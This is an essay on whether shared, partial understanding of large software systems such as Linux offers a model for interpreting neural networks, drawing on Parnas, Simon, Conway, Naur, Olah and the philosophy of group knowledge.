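# Can shared, partial understanding be enough? Large software systems as a model for interpreting neural networks

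## The comparison with large software, and what it would have to show

No single person understands how the whole of a large software system works, and the same is true of large neural networks. The usual software example is Linux, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that divides a computer's processor, memory and devices among other programs. Linux runs most of the world's servers and a great many of its phones. Each of its maintainers knows only part of it, but companies and governments still trust it.

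Partial knowledge is normal in any big codebase (all the source code of a software system, with its tests and build files). The software engineer Sean Goedecke writes in *In defense of not understanding your codebase* that modern systems are too big for anyone, "or even a whole team", to keep in their heads. In a companion essay, *Nobody knows how large software products work*, he says that often only a handful of people in a company can answer a question as simple as whether one type of user can reach a certain feature. Sometimes nobody can, and someone has to investigate as a researcher would.

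Such organizations rely on collective understanding, in which each member of a group understands part of the whole and nobody understands all of it. Whether this could also work for the neural networks behind today's AI systems is an open question. It matters because the people who build those networks do not understand them the way programmers understand programs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says that an ordinary program does something because a human specifically programmed it in, whereas nobody can say at a precise level why a generative AI system chooses one word over another.

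### What keeps a large program working

A program that sends overdue notices for a town library might have three modules, which are parts that people can write, change and understand largely separately. One module records loans, another keeps the calendar of opening days, and the third writes the notices. To work out how late a book is, the notices module sends two dates to the calendar module, which returns the number of opening days between them, excluding the first date and including the second. That rule is an interface. It specifies what one part of a system may rely on another part to do, but not how that part does it. People working on the notices module don't need to know whether the calendar module keeps its holidays in a list or calculates them from the date of Easter.

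Anna is the code owner, or maintainer, of the calendar, which means she is responsible for that part of the codebase and reviews changes to it. When a colleague proposes treating half-days as closed, she rejects the change because she remembers that the library's fines policy treats them as open. The computer scientist Peter Naur called this kind of knowledge the theory of a program. It includes what programmers know about how the program works, why it is built that way and how they can change it. Much of this knowledge is never recorded in the code, so it may be lost if Anna leaves. Engineers measure this risk with the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave most of a codebase without anyone who knows it. For three modules of equal size with one owner each, the truck factor is two.

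Documentation makes up for some of the loss. A note beside the half-day rule explaining the reason for it lets Anna's successor turn down the same bad change. The library may also have a specification, a statement of what a system or part is supposed to do, and people can check the library against it. Tests automate part of that check. One test might request the number of opening days from a Saturday to the following Monday and fail unless the answer is one. A newcomer who breaks the rule then finds out within minutes, even if they had never heard of it.

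None of this protects against one module affecting another without going through its interface. Suppose the calendar reads its holidays from a file that the loans module rewrites every night. Neither module's owner knows about the connection, and both modules pass their own tests. Then one morning two hundred people receive overdue notices for books that are not late.

### What there is to understand in a neural network

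Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, and training produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that then stay fixed. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, interviewing the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, repeated Nanda's description that people "grow" these models rather than design them. The network uses its weights to compute activations, which are numbers that change with each input.

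Researchers can read all of these numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, and adds that the numbers are still not an explanation. Researchers can also alter the numbers. In ablation, they remove or overwrite part of a network to see what changes. This is the basic experiment of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from weights and activations how a network computes its behavior.

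Much of that field's vocabulary comes from Chris Olah, who worked at Google and OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* takes its examples from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Some of its neurons respond to windows, some to wheels, and one in a later layer to cars. Each of these is a feature, a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction among its activations. The weight between two neurons is just a number until a researcher knows what each neuron responds to. The weights into the car neuron can then be read as making it more active when there are windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Olah's group understood the circuit for detecting curves well enough to write a replacement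 from scratch.

Unfortunately many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, so that features overlap. Write the activations of a layer as a list *h* of *d* numbers, and suppose that *h* is roughly a sum of features,

*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₘφₘ,

where each φ is the direction of one feature and each α is the strength with which it is present. As long as *m* is no greater than *d*, all the directions can stand at right angles, and a researcher who measures one feature picks up nothing of the others. With more features than dimensions that is impossible. In small experimental networks that Olah describes, five features ended up sharing two dimensions. Five directions spaced evenly round a circle lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at full strength also registers on each of its neighbors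 at about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees. The overlap does little harm to the network if features are rare enough that neighbors seldom turn up together. It does a good deal of harm to anyone trying to take the network apart.

The main tool against superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a few active features from a dictionary that can have millions of entries. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that many of the extracted features may be illusory or have no effect on what the model does, and that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. People working on the library program know what a module is, but Olah says he has no compelling definition of "feature". Defining features as properties humans can understand would rule out in advance any others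 that a network might use.

### Who made the comparison, and what each of them claimed

Two texts from 1 November 2019 compared neural networks to very large bodies of code. In one, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), reported Olah's belief that something like reverse compilation is possible for networks. Compiling turns the source code that programmers write into instructions for a machine. Olah had in mind turning a trained network into code that people can understand. The code might be as large as the entire Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network. The reason for hope was that networks do seem to learn meaningful features, so people willing to spend the effort could inspect every neuron. Hubinger cautioned that the post was his own interpretation, and Olah commented below it that it was pretty accurate.

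In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked what "faithful" meant. Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah's, offered a working definition in which the readable version should be able to replace the original network without affecting its final accuracy. That standard is demanding, but two systems with the same average accuracy can still differ on rare inputs. Other readers doubted that anyone could get that far. Daniel Filan pointed out that a network may use concepts that are easy to understand but hard to recover from its wiring, as neuroscientists find with brains, and he did not expect inspecting every neuron by hand to scale. Ben Pace observed that it is very hard to make an inherited codebase secure if it was built without security.

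Olah's claim, as evhub reports it, concerns the size and readability of the result. It doesn't address how many people would have to read it or how they would divide the work. Juliano (2019) makes the argument about groups in *Position Paper*, starting from the billions of lines of open-source software now in use. He says no one could understand all of it, but people understand it collectively because they specialize and work in teams. He then asks us to imagine a machine-learning model of hundreds of billions of lines. If each part were legible, he argues, nothing in principle would prevent people from coping "by adding one more human" and repeating the step until they collectively understood the model well enough.

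Juliano's condition is hard to meet. He is writing about a proposed kind of machine learning whose models are source code that a reasonably skilled engineer can follow. He concedes that early versions would probably be unreadable, full of functions with meaningless names, and that incomprehensible source code "is just another type of opaque model". His argument therefore applies to existing networks only if someone first carries out the translation Olah hoped for. He also fears that a group of engineers might be too slow, and a rough calculation supports him. Goedecke describes companies with hundreds of millions of lines of code and thousands of engineers, or roughly 100,000 lines per engineer. At that ratio, a model of 100 billion lines would need a million engineers. For this case, Juliano suggests a chain of trusted AI systems, each better able than the last to comprehend its successor.

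In June 2022 Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, worked the comparison out in more detail, with a table that matches the parts of a program to the parts of a network:

| Regular computer programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary (the compiled instructions) | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine | Network architecture |
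| Program state, or memory | Activations of a layer |
| Variable, or memory location | Neuron, or feature direction |

The table supports an argument about how hard networks are to interpret. A network can receive so many different inputs that nobody could learn its behavior by trying them all, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. Ordinary programs have the same problem, and programmers get around it by reading the code, which is a short description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but compiled operating systems are very large too, and people have often managed to understand those. Olah concludes that interpreting a network should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. In his talk, he guesses that any interesting network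 is probably harder to understand than the Linux kernel.

But the table compares a network with a compiled program studied by someone who didn't write it. The table has no counterpart to source code, as Olah stresses in the talk, or to owners, tests or documentation. Trust in Linux comes from people who have the source code and in many cases wrote it. A team studying a network is in the far worse position of a team that has only the binary.

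The opposite conclusion is as old as the comparison. By 2015 people in online discussions of AI were already arguing that a kernel or a processor can be understood piece by piece, but a network cannot. A processor's adding circuits do only simple arithmetic, as neurons do, but engineers also designed and named the levels between those circuits and the whole machine, so a person can work up from one to the other. Knowing that each neuron is simple is therefore not enough to understand a network. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) discusses a celebrated success in which researchers reverse-engineered the method of a small network trained on modular arithmetic. It argues that even after a success like that, people may understand some pieces of a network and still have no idea what kind of mathematical object all the pieces form together. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic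 AI Interpretability* goes further and treats networks as complex systems, in which the whole is more than the sum of its parts. If that is right in the strong sense, explaining every part would still leave the behavior of the whole unexplained, however many people shared the work.

The two cases also differ in their history. *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer whose builders could have fully explained what every number in it meant. Nobody could do that for all of Linux, but for nearly every line there was once a person who knew why it was there, so the maintainers' task is mostly to preserve an existing understanding. No one ever had that understanding of a neural network. However, Goedecke reports that he has taken over abandoned codebases that nobody at the company knew any longer, by following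 one path through the program from end to end and branching out from there. Olah proposes a similar approach for networks, starting with a rigorous understanding of small portions and expanding them. But Goedecke was reading text that people had written for other people to read.

### Four conditions

For collective understanding to justify trust in a system, four things have to hold.

1. The system divides into parts that people can understand separately.
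2. People can state what the parts do to one another, and can check it.
3. For each part someone has, or can recover, an understanding that outlasts changes to the system.
4. Tests and monitoring catch enough of what understanding misses.

The comparison with large software would have to show that a neural network has separable parts, that their interactions can be checked, that knowledge of each part lasts, and that there are adequate tests. All four conditions are matters of degree, and strength in one can make up for some weakness in another.

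Juliano's extra human is useful only if the parts are separable. If they aren't, each newcomer has to learn everything the others know before contributing, and the size of the group stops mattering. The interactions between parts must also be checkable. In the example of the library's holiday file, both owners understood their own modules perfectly but were wrong about the program. It is easy to make a similar error with a network. Barez and colleagues note that researchers may find a real computation behind some behavior but miss others that contribute to it, and that it is then hard to tell whether the known one would be enough by itself.

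Lasting knowledge means something different for code and for weights. A change to Linux alters certain lines, and the owner of those lines can read the difference. When developers train a network further, they may shift any or all of its weights, so a researcher who understood a circuit before the change has to check again that the account still holds. Adequate testing seems to be the easiest condition for networks to meet, because running a model on thousands of prompts takes little time or money, though how many tests are enough depends on what people want to be sure of.

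### Repairing, predicting and ruling out

A librarian might want three different things from the person who looks after the program. She might want a fault repaired, such as a notice that reached a reader a day early. Someone traces that notice through the program, finds the mistake, corrects it and runs the tests. This takes local understanding, which makes up most of the partial knowledge that Goedecke defends. Such repairs are harder in neural networks. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers can locate a mechanism and confirm by experiment that it affects a behavior, yet still be unable to control that behavior reliably, or find that a change that works in one model fails in another.

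Or she might want to predict, say, how many notices will go out next week. If next week resembles last year, she can make a decent prediction from last year's figures without understanding the program. Conversely, Juliano observes that a person can understand the description of a program without being able to predict easily what it will do when it runs. He thinks very advanced models would probably produce output that people could not follow even as a group, however legible the code.

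Finally, she might want to be sure that the program will never send one reader's borrowing record to another. For that, somebody has to consider every way the program can put a name and an address together in a letter, including through modules that seem to have nothing to do with addresses. Repairing faults as they appear is not enough, and neither are last year's figures. Software engineers can sometimes give this assurance through formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They have done it for a small kernel called seL4, which Juliano cites as an example of how complicated and costly the work is. Linux as a whole has no such proof, and people who trust it are largely trusting that somebody will find and repair what goes wrong.

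With AI systems, safety researchers worry most about ruling out dangerous behavior. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioral tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, so they count ruling out dangerous behavior among the purposes that require looking inside the model. Olah describes the ambition as being able to say that a model "will never deliberately do X" in any situation it could be in, and he calls this a North Star and a long way off. A group that has explained nine tenths of a network may be well placed to repair it, but the unexplained tenth could still lead the model to do X.

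Researchers disagree about whether to aim so high. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards problems where it can measure progress with today's models. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of full understanding, arguing partly that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. The pragmatic approach is well suited to repair and some kinds of prediction, but it is harder to see how it could establish that a network will never do something.

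Olah names the scale of the models and superposition as two obstacles to such a statement. He is fairly optimistic about scale, and hopes AI systems will help by automating the work. Superposition worries him more, because an undiscovered feature might activate very rarely and completely change the model's behavior when it does. Juliano's remedy helps with scale, since more people or machines can work through a longer list of features. It doesn't solve superposition, because they still can't inspect a feature that no method has yet separated from its neighbors.

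## Arguments from software design: how a system can be built so that no one needs to know all of it

Anna, who owns the library's calendar module, can ignore most of the program only because somebody divided it well. By 1970 textbooks recommended splitting large programs into modules, but they usually gave no advice on where to split them. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas divided one small program in two ways and compared how much each programmer would have to know.

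### One indexing program, divided twice

The program makes a keyword index. It takes lines of text, forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. From the title *War and Peace* it makes the entries "War and Peace", "and Peace War" and "Peace War and". A reader who remembers only the word "peace" can then find the book under P. Parnas says a good programmer could write the program within a week or two, so it doesn't really need modules, but he treats it as a large project for the sake of the example.

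Parnas's first division follows the order of the work. An input module reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each machine word (the unit in which the computer handles memory) and keeping a table of where each line starts. A second module builds a table of where each shift starts. The alphabetizer makes another table with the same entries in alphabetical order, and the output module uses these tables to print the index. A fifth module runs the other four in turn. From small experiments, he thought most programmers would divide the job roughly like this.

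The second division adds a module for line storage, and only the person who writes that module needs to know how the characters are stored in memory. Everyone else accesses them through functions. CHAR(r, w, c) returns character c of word w in line r, so if *War and Peace* is line 1, CHAR(1, 3, 1) is P. The circular shifter has a similar function for the characters of each shift. Other modules can use it as if all the shifts were stored in a list, although the shifter may compute each character on demand. The alphabetizer provides ITH(i), the number of the shift that comes i-th in alphabetical order. Here ITH(1) is 2, because the second shift, "and Peace War", comes first. The programmer of the output module needs to know only these functions.

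Both versions work. They differ in what happens when somebody wants to change a decision behind the program. Parnas lists five decisions that are likely to change:

| Decision | Modules to alter in the first division | Modules to alter in the second division |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | all | 1 |
| Packing four characters into a machine word | all | 1 |
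| Making a table of the shifts instead of storing them in full | 3 | 1 |
| Sorting the whole list before printing | at least 2 | 1 |

In the first division the tables are the interfaces, so everyone who uses a table depends on its layout. In the second, each module contains a decision that people working on the other modules can ignore. Parnas calls this information hiding. He advises designers to list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and build a module around each, instead of starting from a flowchart.

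Information hiding also affects how much people have to read. To understand the output module in the first division, a programmer has to know something about the alphabetizer, the shifter and the input module, because some features of the tables make sense only to someone who knows how those modules work. Parnas concludes that the first system "will only be comprehensible as a whole". He thinks the second avoids this, though he calls that a subjective judgment. The first division also consists of small modules with well-defined interfaces, so a system can have both and still fail the condition of separable parts, because nobody can understand one part without studying the others.

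Even in a program this small, Parnas made what he classes as a design error in one of his own interfaces. He specified the order in which the circular shifter lists its shifts, which no other module needed to know. This ruled out a good design in which the shifter produces the shifts in alphabetical order and the alphabetizer has nothing to do.

Parnas also points out that the two versions could be identical once a machine has translated them into runnable form. The modules exist in the program's text and in the assignment of work. People use them to understand and change the program, but the computer can run it without them. The second version could run slowly because its modules call one another so often, so he suggests that the translating tool insert one module's routines directly into another's code. The boundaries may then be hard to see in the result. Someone who has only the compiled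 program therefore can't count on finding its modules, however well the designers chose them. In Olah's comparison, a network's weights correspond to a compiled program. There might be a useful way to divide a network even if its weights show no obvious boundaries, but no designer created a division for researchers to recover.

### Watchmakers, safes and rooms

Ten years before Parnas, the social scientist Herbert Simon asked in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) why complex systems that nobody designed so often have parts within parts. He explained it with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Both make watches of 1,000 pieces and often have to stop to answer the phone. When Tempus stops, his unfinished watch falls apart completely. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When he stops,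 only the unit he is working on falls apart.

Suppose the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each piece added. Tempus finishes a watch only if he gets through 1,000 pieces undisturbed, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million by Simon's figure. Hora has to complete 111 units per watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but he finishes each with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, about nine in ten. On average an interruption costs Tempus the work of about 100 pieces and costs Hora about five. Simon multiplies the ratios:

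(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99¹⁰ / 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 4,000.

Tempus therefore takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to make a watch. This estimate is rough, and counting every piece that each man tries to fit gives about 2.3 million for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora. That ratio, about 2,000, is still large enough to put Tempus out of business.

Simon uses this story about building things mainly to argue that complex forms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms. Another of his examples is closer to the position of people trying to understand a system. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. Someone who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at the right setting, the average falls to about 500, and ten people could take a dial each. Without the clicks, only the complete combination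 gives any sign of success, so extra people barely help. Juliano's plan to keep adding humans likewise needs something like the clicks, so that people can tell when they have understood one part.

Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles start at very different temperatures. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long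 run, the other rooms affect it only in an aggregate way.

Simon concedes that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems have this property, but he thinks it is common in nature, often with exceptions. In an economy, for instance, most industries deal mainly with a few others, but consumption is strongly linked to nearly all of them. He also raises the possibility that important systems without such a structure exist but largely escape our observation and understanding, which would make the world look more orderly than it is. He leaves open how far this is so. Anyone who finds tidy circuits in a neural network has the same problem, because untidy ones would be harder to notice.

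### Counting the pairs

Dividing a system well greatly reduces the number of interactions to check. If a system has 1,000 parts and any of them may affect any other, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs to check. If the parts are divided into 50 modules of 20, each module has 190 internal pairs. That makes 9,500 pairs within modules, plus 1,225 pairs of modules, for a total of 10,725 checks, about 2 percent of the original number. The owner of a module has to know its 190 pairs and its interfaces with at most 49 other modules. Without the division, fifty people sharing the work equally would each have 9,990 pairs to check, and any of those pairs might involve parts they had never seen.

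But this reduction in checks depends on the second condition, checkable interactions. The 1,225 checks between modules can replace checks of all 490,000 pairs of parts in different modules only if those parts affect one another solely through the interfaces. The holiday file in the library program broke that rule. If even one connection may bypass the interfaces and nobody has any idea where, somebody has to search all 490,000 pairs for it, and the advantage of dividing the system is lost.

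The count also shows that adding people helps only up to a point. If the system doubles to 2,000 parts in 100 modules, the pairs inside modules double to 19,000, but the pairs of modules quadruple to 4,950. Past a certain size, the modules must be grouped too, as Hora grouped his units.

### Who decides where the boundaries go

The boundaries between modules in a company's software tend to match the divisions between the people who build it. The programmer Melvin Conway proposed in 1968 that an organization will produce "a design whose structure is a copy of the organization's communication structure", an idea that Fred Brooks later named Conway's law. The reasoning is that two modules can't work together correctly unless their designers talk to each other, so the connections in the software end up matching who talks to whom.

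Adrian Colyer's *How Do Committees Invent? and Ironies of Automation* (2020) discusses a less familiar part of Conway's argument. When managers set up a design team, they rule out designs that would need lines of communication the team doesn't have. Conway thought two people working for a year would produce a different system from a hundred people working for a week, and probably a better one. When a system becomes almost too complex for its first designer to understand, Conway wrote, the designer is tempted to delegate and must either simplify the system or lose control of it.

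Conway's law gives software engineers a reason to expect modules to match their owners, since the same arrangement of people produced both. Researchers who study a trained network have no such reason, because organizing themselves into fifty teams does not give the network fifty separable parts. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces usable boundaries of its own.

Conway offered little evidence for his law. *Harvard Business Review* rejected his paper because he had not proved his thesis, and he later attributed the rejection more to differing notions of proof than to the paper itself. Other researchers have since measured how ownership and team structure relate to software faults.

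### What the documents left out

Parnas and Conway were concerned with how people divide a system. Peter Naur doubted that even good structure and good documents were enough to keep a program in order after its makers had gone. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he takes the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, a person who has a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of code corresponds to. They can also see which existing facility a requested change resembles. Naur argues that nobody could write down rules for seeing such resemblances, any more than for recognizing faces or tunes.

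He supports this with two cases. In the first, a group he calls A had written a compiler that worked very well. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. They received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, B's proposals for the extension ignored facilities built into the compiler that the documents discussed at length. B had instead designed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this at once when they reviewed the proposals, and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Later, other programmers took over B's compiler without A's help. About ten years on, someone from group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that additions of many kinds had made it entirely ineffective.

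The second case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The producer's programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for years, starting while it was still being designed. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran the system at customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they regularly ran into difficulties that the producer's programmers could easily resolve.

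Naur concludes from this that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice that it is dead only when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Newcomers can acquire the theory by working closely with people who already have it, much as someone learns a musical instrument. Armin Ronacher, quoted in Willison (2026), similarly writes that a project's shared understanding exists partly in code reviews, conversations and arguments. He adds that before AI agents wrote code, programmers maintained some of this understanding simply because they had to ask each other questions before changing anything.

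Naur's paper raises a more basic objection to collective understanding. He holds that a theory in a person's mind has no inherent division into parts. If so, dividing code into good modules doesn't necessarily divide the knowledge needed to change it well. Yet Naur also says that a team can possess a theory, and doesn't explain how its members share it. He complains that a study of a large commercial system omits what one would want to know, which is how the design decisions were spread among its 500 programmers.

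### Can engineers bring a program back to life?

Naur writes that recovering the theory of a program from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He advises companies to discard a dead program and let the new team solve the problem from scratch. In July 2026 Goedecke replied that anyone who has been an effective engineer at a large company knows this is wrong.

One of Goedecke's reasons is that engineers do revive abandoned code, as he has himself. The other is that they usually can't follow Naur's advice, because a large system with users contains thousands of odd cases that even a team familiar with it couldn't reproduce from scratch. In successful rewrites, engineers begin by splitting the old code into small isolated pieces and replacing them one at a time, so they have to be able to change the old system to replace it. Goedecke acknowledges that Naur may have had smaller programs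 in mind. The compiler GCC grew from about a hundred thousand lines in 1987 to over fourteen million in 2015. Goedecke thinks rewriting one or two hundred thousand lines might be fairly straightforward, but not one or two million.

The programmer Jani Hartikainen answered in August with *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026). He agrees that engineers can learn a codebase they have never seen and that full rewrites are often impractical. But he says these engineers build a new mental model rather than recover the original theory, because the code doesn't contain the thinking that produced it. He suggests that Naur's advice about rewriting might work better for a single component than for a whole system.

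On this reading, Naur's claim can stand, but it has little practical effect. It may be impossible to recover exactly what the first programmers thought, but a maintainer only needs to understand the program well enough to change it safely. If Naur meant that newcomers can't get that understanding from the code, Goedecke's experience is evidence against him. Naur himself weakens the claim a few lines later, when he calls revival "at best costly" and says the new theory may differ from the old. His advice to start again should also be dropped for large systems.

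The compiler case is much stronger. Group B were motivated and well informed, but only someone from group A saw what was wrong with their proposals. An engineer who revives an abandoned codebase and ships changes that pass the tests may be in group B's position without knowing it, because everyone who could have told her has left. Goedecke's successes are therefore compatible with the slow decay that Naur describes.

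Their disagreement over partial knowledge matters more for trust. Goedecke says that in a large enough codebase everyone works with an incorrect theory. Hartikainen asks, without answering, whether such a theory is incorrect or merely incomplete. An owner who knows she doesn't understand the loans module can ask its owner before relying on it. If she wrongly believes that only the calendar uses the holiday file, she has no reason to ask anyone. Good interfaces make it fairly safe to know only part of a system, but they don't protect people from being wrong about the rest. A company needs tests, or a colleague who knows better, to catch those mistakes.

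Naur's claim that recovering a program's lost theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible" doesn't apply to neural networks, because they have no lost theory to recover. This dispute doesn't rule out building a first one, but researchers have to do it without the equivalent of Naur's group A, which built the original compiler and could review proposed changes to it.

Nobody knows how often revival works. Goedecke doesn't say how many abandoned codebases new owners failed to revive, and Naur describes two cases, which he saw himself or heard about from people directly involved. Parnas, Simon and Conway also argue from design and experience and give no success rates.

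### When engineers measure instead

In 2020 the programmer Nelson Elhage wrote two essays that together show where detailed understanding is worth the effort. According to his website, he has since worked on reverse-engineering large language models at Anthropic. The first essay, *Computers can be understood*, grants that no one understands every layer of a modern web application, from the transistors up through the operating system to the browser. But an engineer can understand all the layers roughly, and any one of them as deeply as a task requires. Each layer's behavior can mostly be predicted from the layer below. Much of the source code is public, and where it isn't, a determined engineer can work out how the software behaves by experiment. Elhage has seen senior Linux developers track down a fault from a single crash report, and Solaris engineers told him that they aimed to explain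 every crash of their kernel that way.

On this view, people can safely leave most of a system unexamined because they could examine any part of it if they had to. Giving each part an owner isn't enough to make that possible. Elhage finds that the trickiest bugs often involve several layers and make sense only to someone who can move between them. He once traced a fault to a single flipped bit in his computer's memory, which he couldn't have explained without knowing how software libraries, the kernel, the file system and the hardware worked together. Attackers also care about what a system does, whatever its interfaces specify. An organization therefore needs some people who can work across several parts, in addition to the owners of each part.

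A week later Elhage described systems where this approach had worked badly for him. In a distributed system, which runs on many machines, messages arrive in effectively random order, and the services contain far more code than one engineer can study. At the payments company Stripe he investigated at length why individual machines had failed, and never solved many of the cases. He came to think it was usually better to work on making the whole system survive such failures. By contrast, he thinks people could explain most errors from web pages running in users' browsers, but the causes are so varied and change so fast that investigating each error is mostly wasted effort. Teams instead group the errors and investigate only the common ones.

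Engineers call a codebase that has grown too fast under too much pressure a big ball of mud. Every rule about how such a program works has acquired exceptions, and its features work almost by chance, through interactions between distant parts that a good division of the program would let people ignore. An engineer who reads in a code comment that something can never happen does better to add a line that records whether it happens, and then watch. Elhage still uses mental models in such codebases, but only to form guesses that he checks against the running system.

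His last example is deep learning. During a sabbatical he wrote a program of about 200 lines to train a network to play the video game Pong. The network improved for a while, then broke down as its parameters went to infinity. He spent months, on and off, adding measurements and combing through the numbers for the moment it first went wrong. He found the cause mostly by accident: the program was feeding video frames into the training step one position out of place. He now recommends starting from the simplest version that works, changing one small thing at a time, and checking the data with great care, since the part of the program that handles it is still ordinary code. The fault was hard to find even though Elhage's program was a thousandth the size of Naur's monitoring system. The network learned something even from the misaligned frames, so anyone who checked only whether it was improving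 would at first have concluded that the program was correct.

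## Philosophical arguments: can a group understand what none of its members understands?

If a team can have the theory of a program, as Naur thought, its members must share an understanding of it, which is more than knowing a list of facts. When Anna tells a colleague that half-days count as open, he knows the rule and can pass it on to anyone. Suppose the library then starts opening on Sunday evenings without staff, and someone asks whether those evenings count too. Anna can work out an answer because she sees how the half-day rule follows from the fines policy. Her colleague doesn't know what the rule depends on, so he has to ask her.

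People can pass on knowledge of a fact by telling one another. Philosophers disagree about whether people can pass on an understanding of why the fact is true in the same way, since understanding seems to require each person to grasp how the facts fit together. A group whose members each know some of the facts might therefore include nobody who understands the whole.

### A chain of experts

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors. They and their colleagues spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, then divided into five groups to find 47 events in more than two million pictures. Hardwig writes that many authors of such a paper won't know how a particular number in it was obtained. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require.

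Hardwig reduces this kind of dependence to a chain of five people. In a kernel, it might look like this:

- A maintains the disk driver, and knows that it reports a write as finished only when the data is on the disk.
- B maintains the memory code, and knows that it keeps changed data until the driver sends that report.
- C maintains the file system. C takes A's word about the driver, and knows that if A is right, every file marked as saved is on the disk.
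- D prepares releases. D takes the word of B and C, and knows that if both are right, saved files survive a power cut.
- E runs a hospital's servers and takes D's word.

Hardwig offers two answers to whether anyone knows that saved files survive a power cut. Perhaps D and E know it "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. Or perhaps only the community of five knows it. He thinks the second answer may be easier to accept, because it preserves the idea that whoever knows something must understand it and have the evidence. Rejecting both would mean that most scientific research never produces knowledge.

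He also claims that E's reasons for trusting D show only that D knows what he is talking about, and are not evidence about power cuts. Moretti's *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence* uses probability theory to argue that this is wrong on a natural definition of evidence. Whoever is right, E's trust is only as reliable as the claims it rests on. If each of the four technical claims has an independent 98 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.98⁴, or about 92 percent. For an argument that needs forty such claims, it is about 45 percent.

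Hardwig's argument gives engineers good reason to rely on work they can't check themselves, which any division of labor requires. It also makes adequate tests more important. He points out that a layperson can usually check an expert only by asking other experts. E can also cut the power to a spare server and see whether the files survive. That test doesn't depend on anyone's word, though it covers only one server and one moment.

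### What a group has to be able to do

Hardwig's community knows something but may not understand it. In *Group Understanding*, Boyd (2019) sets three minimum requirements for understanding. Whoever understands something must represent it along with the reasons for it, get it right, and grasp how the reasons support it. Grasping is usually a matter of ability. For example, a person who grasps an explanation can put it in her own words and apply it to a similar case.

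On the simplest account, a group understands whatever most of its members understand. Boyd shows that this can give contradictory results. Suppose a kernel crashed because the disk was full and the network was slow, and three maintainers investigate. The first blames only the disk, the second blames only the network, and the third blames both. Two of the three accept each cause, so if they vote on the causes separately, the group reaches the right explanation. But only one of the three accepts the full explanation, so if they vote on it as a whole, the group rejects it.

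Boyd prefers an account in which a group can grasp what no member grasps. The material must be represented somewhere in the group, and the members must rely on one another, knowing that they share a goal none of them could reach alone. He compares two garages staffed by equally good specialists. At one, the mechanics trust each other and pass cars along in a set order. At the other, they work in isolation and keep rechecking each other's work. Both can fix a noise caused jointly by the brakes and the wheel alignment, but only the first can tell the owner what caused it. In a large organization, Boyd allows teams to rely on one another instead of requiring every pair of people to do so.

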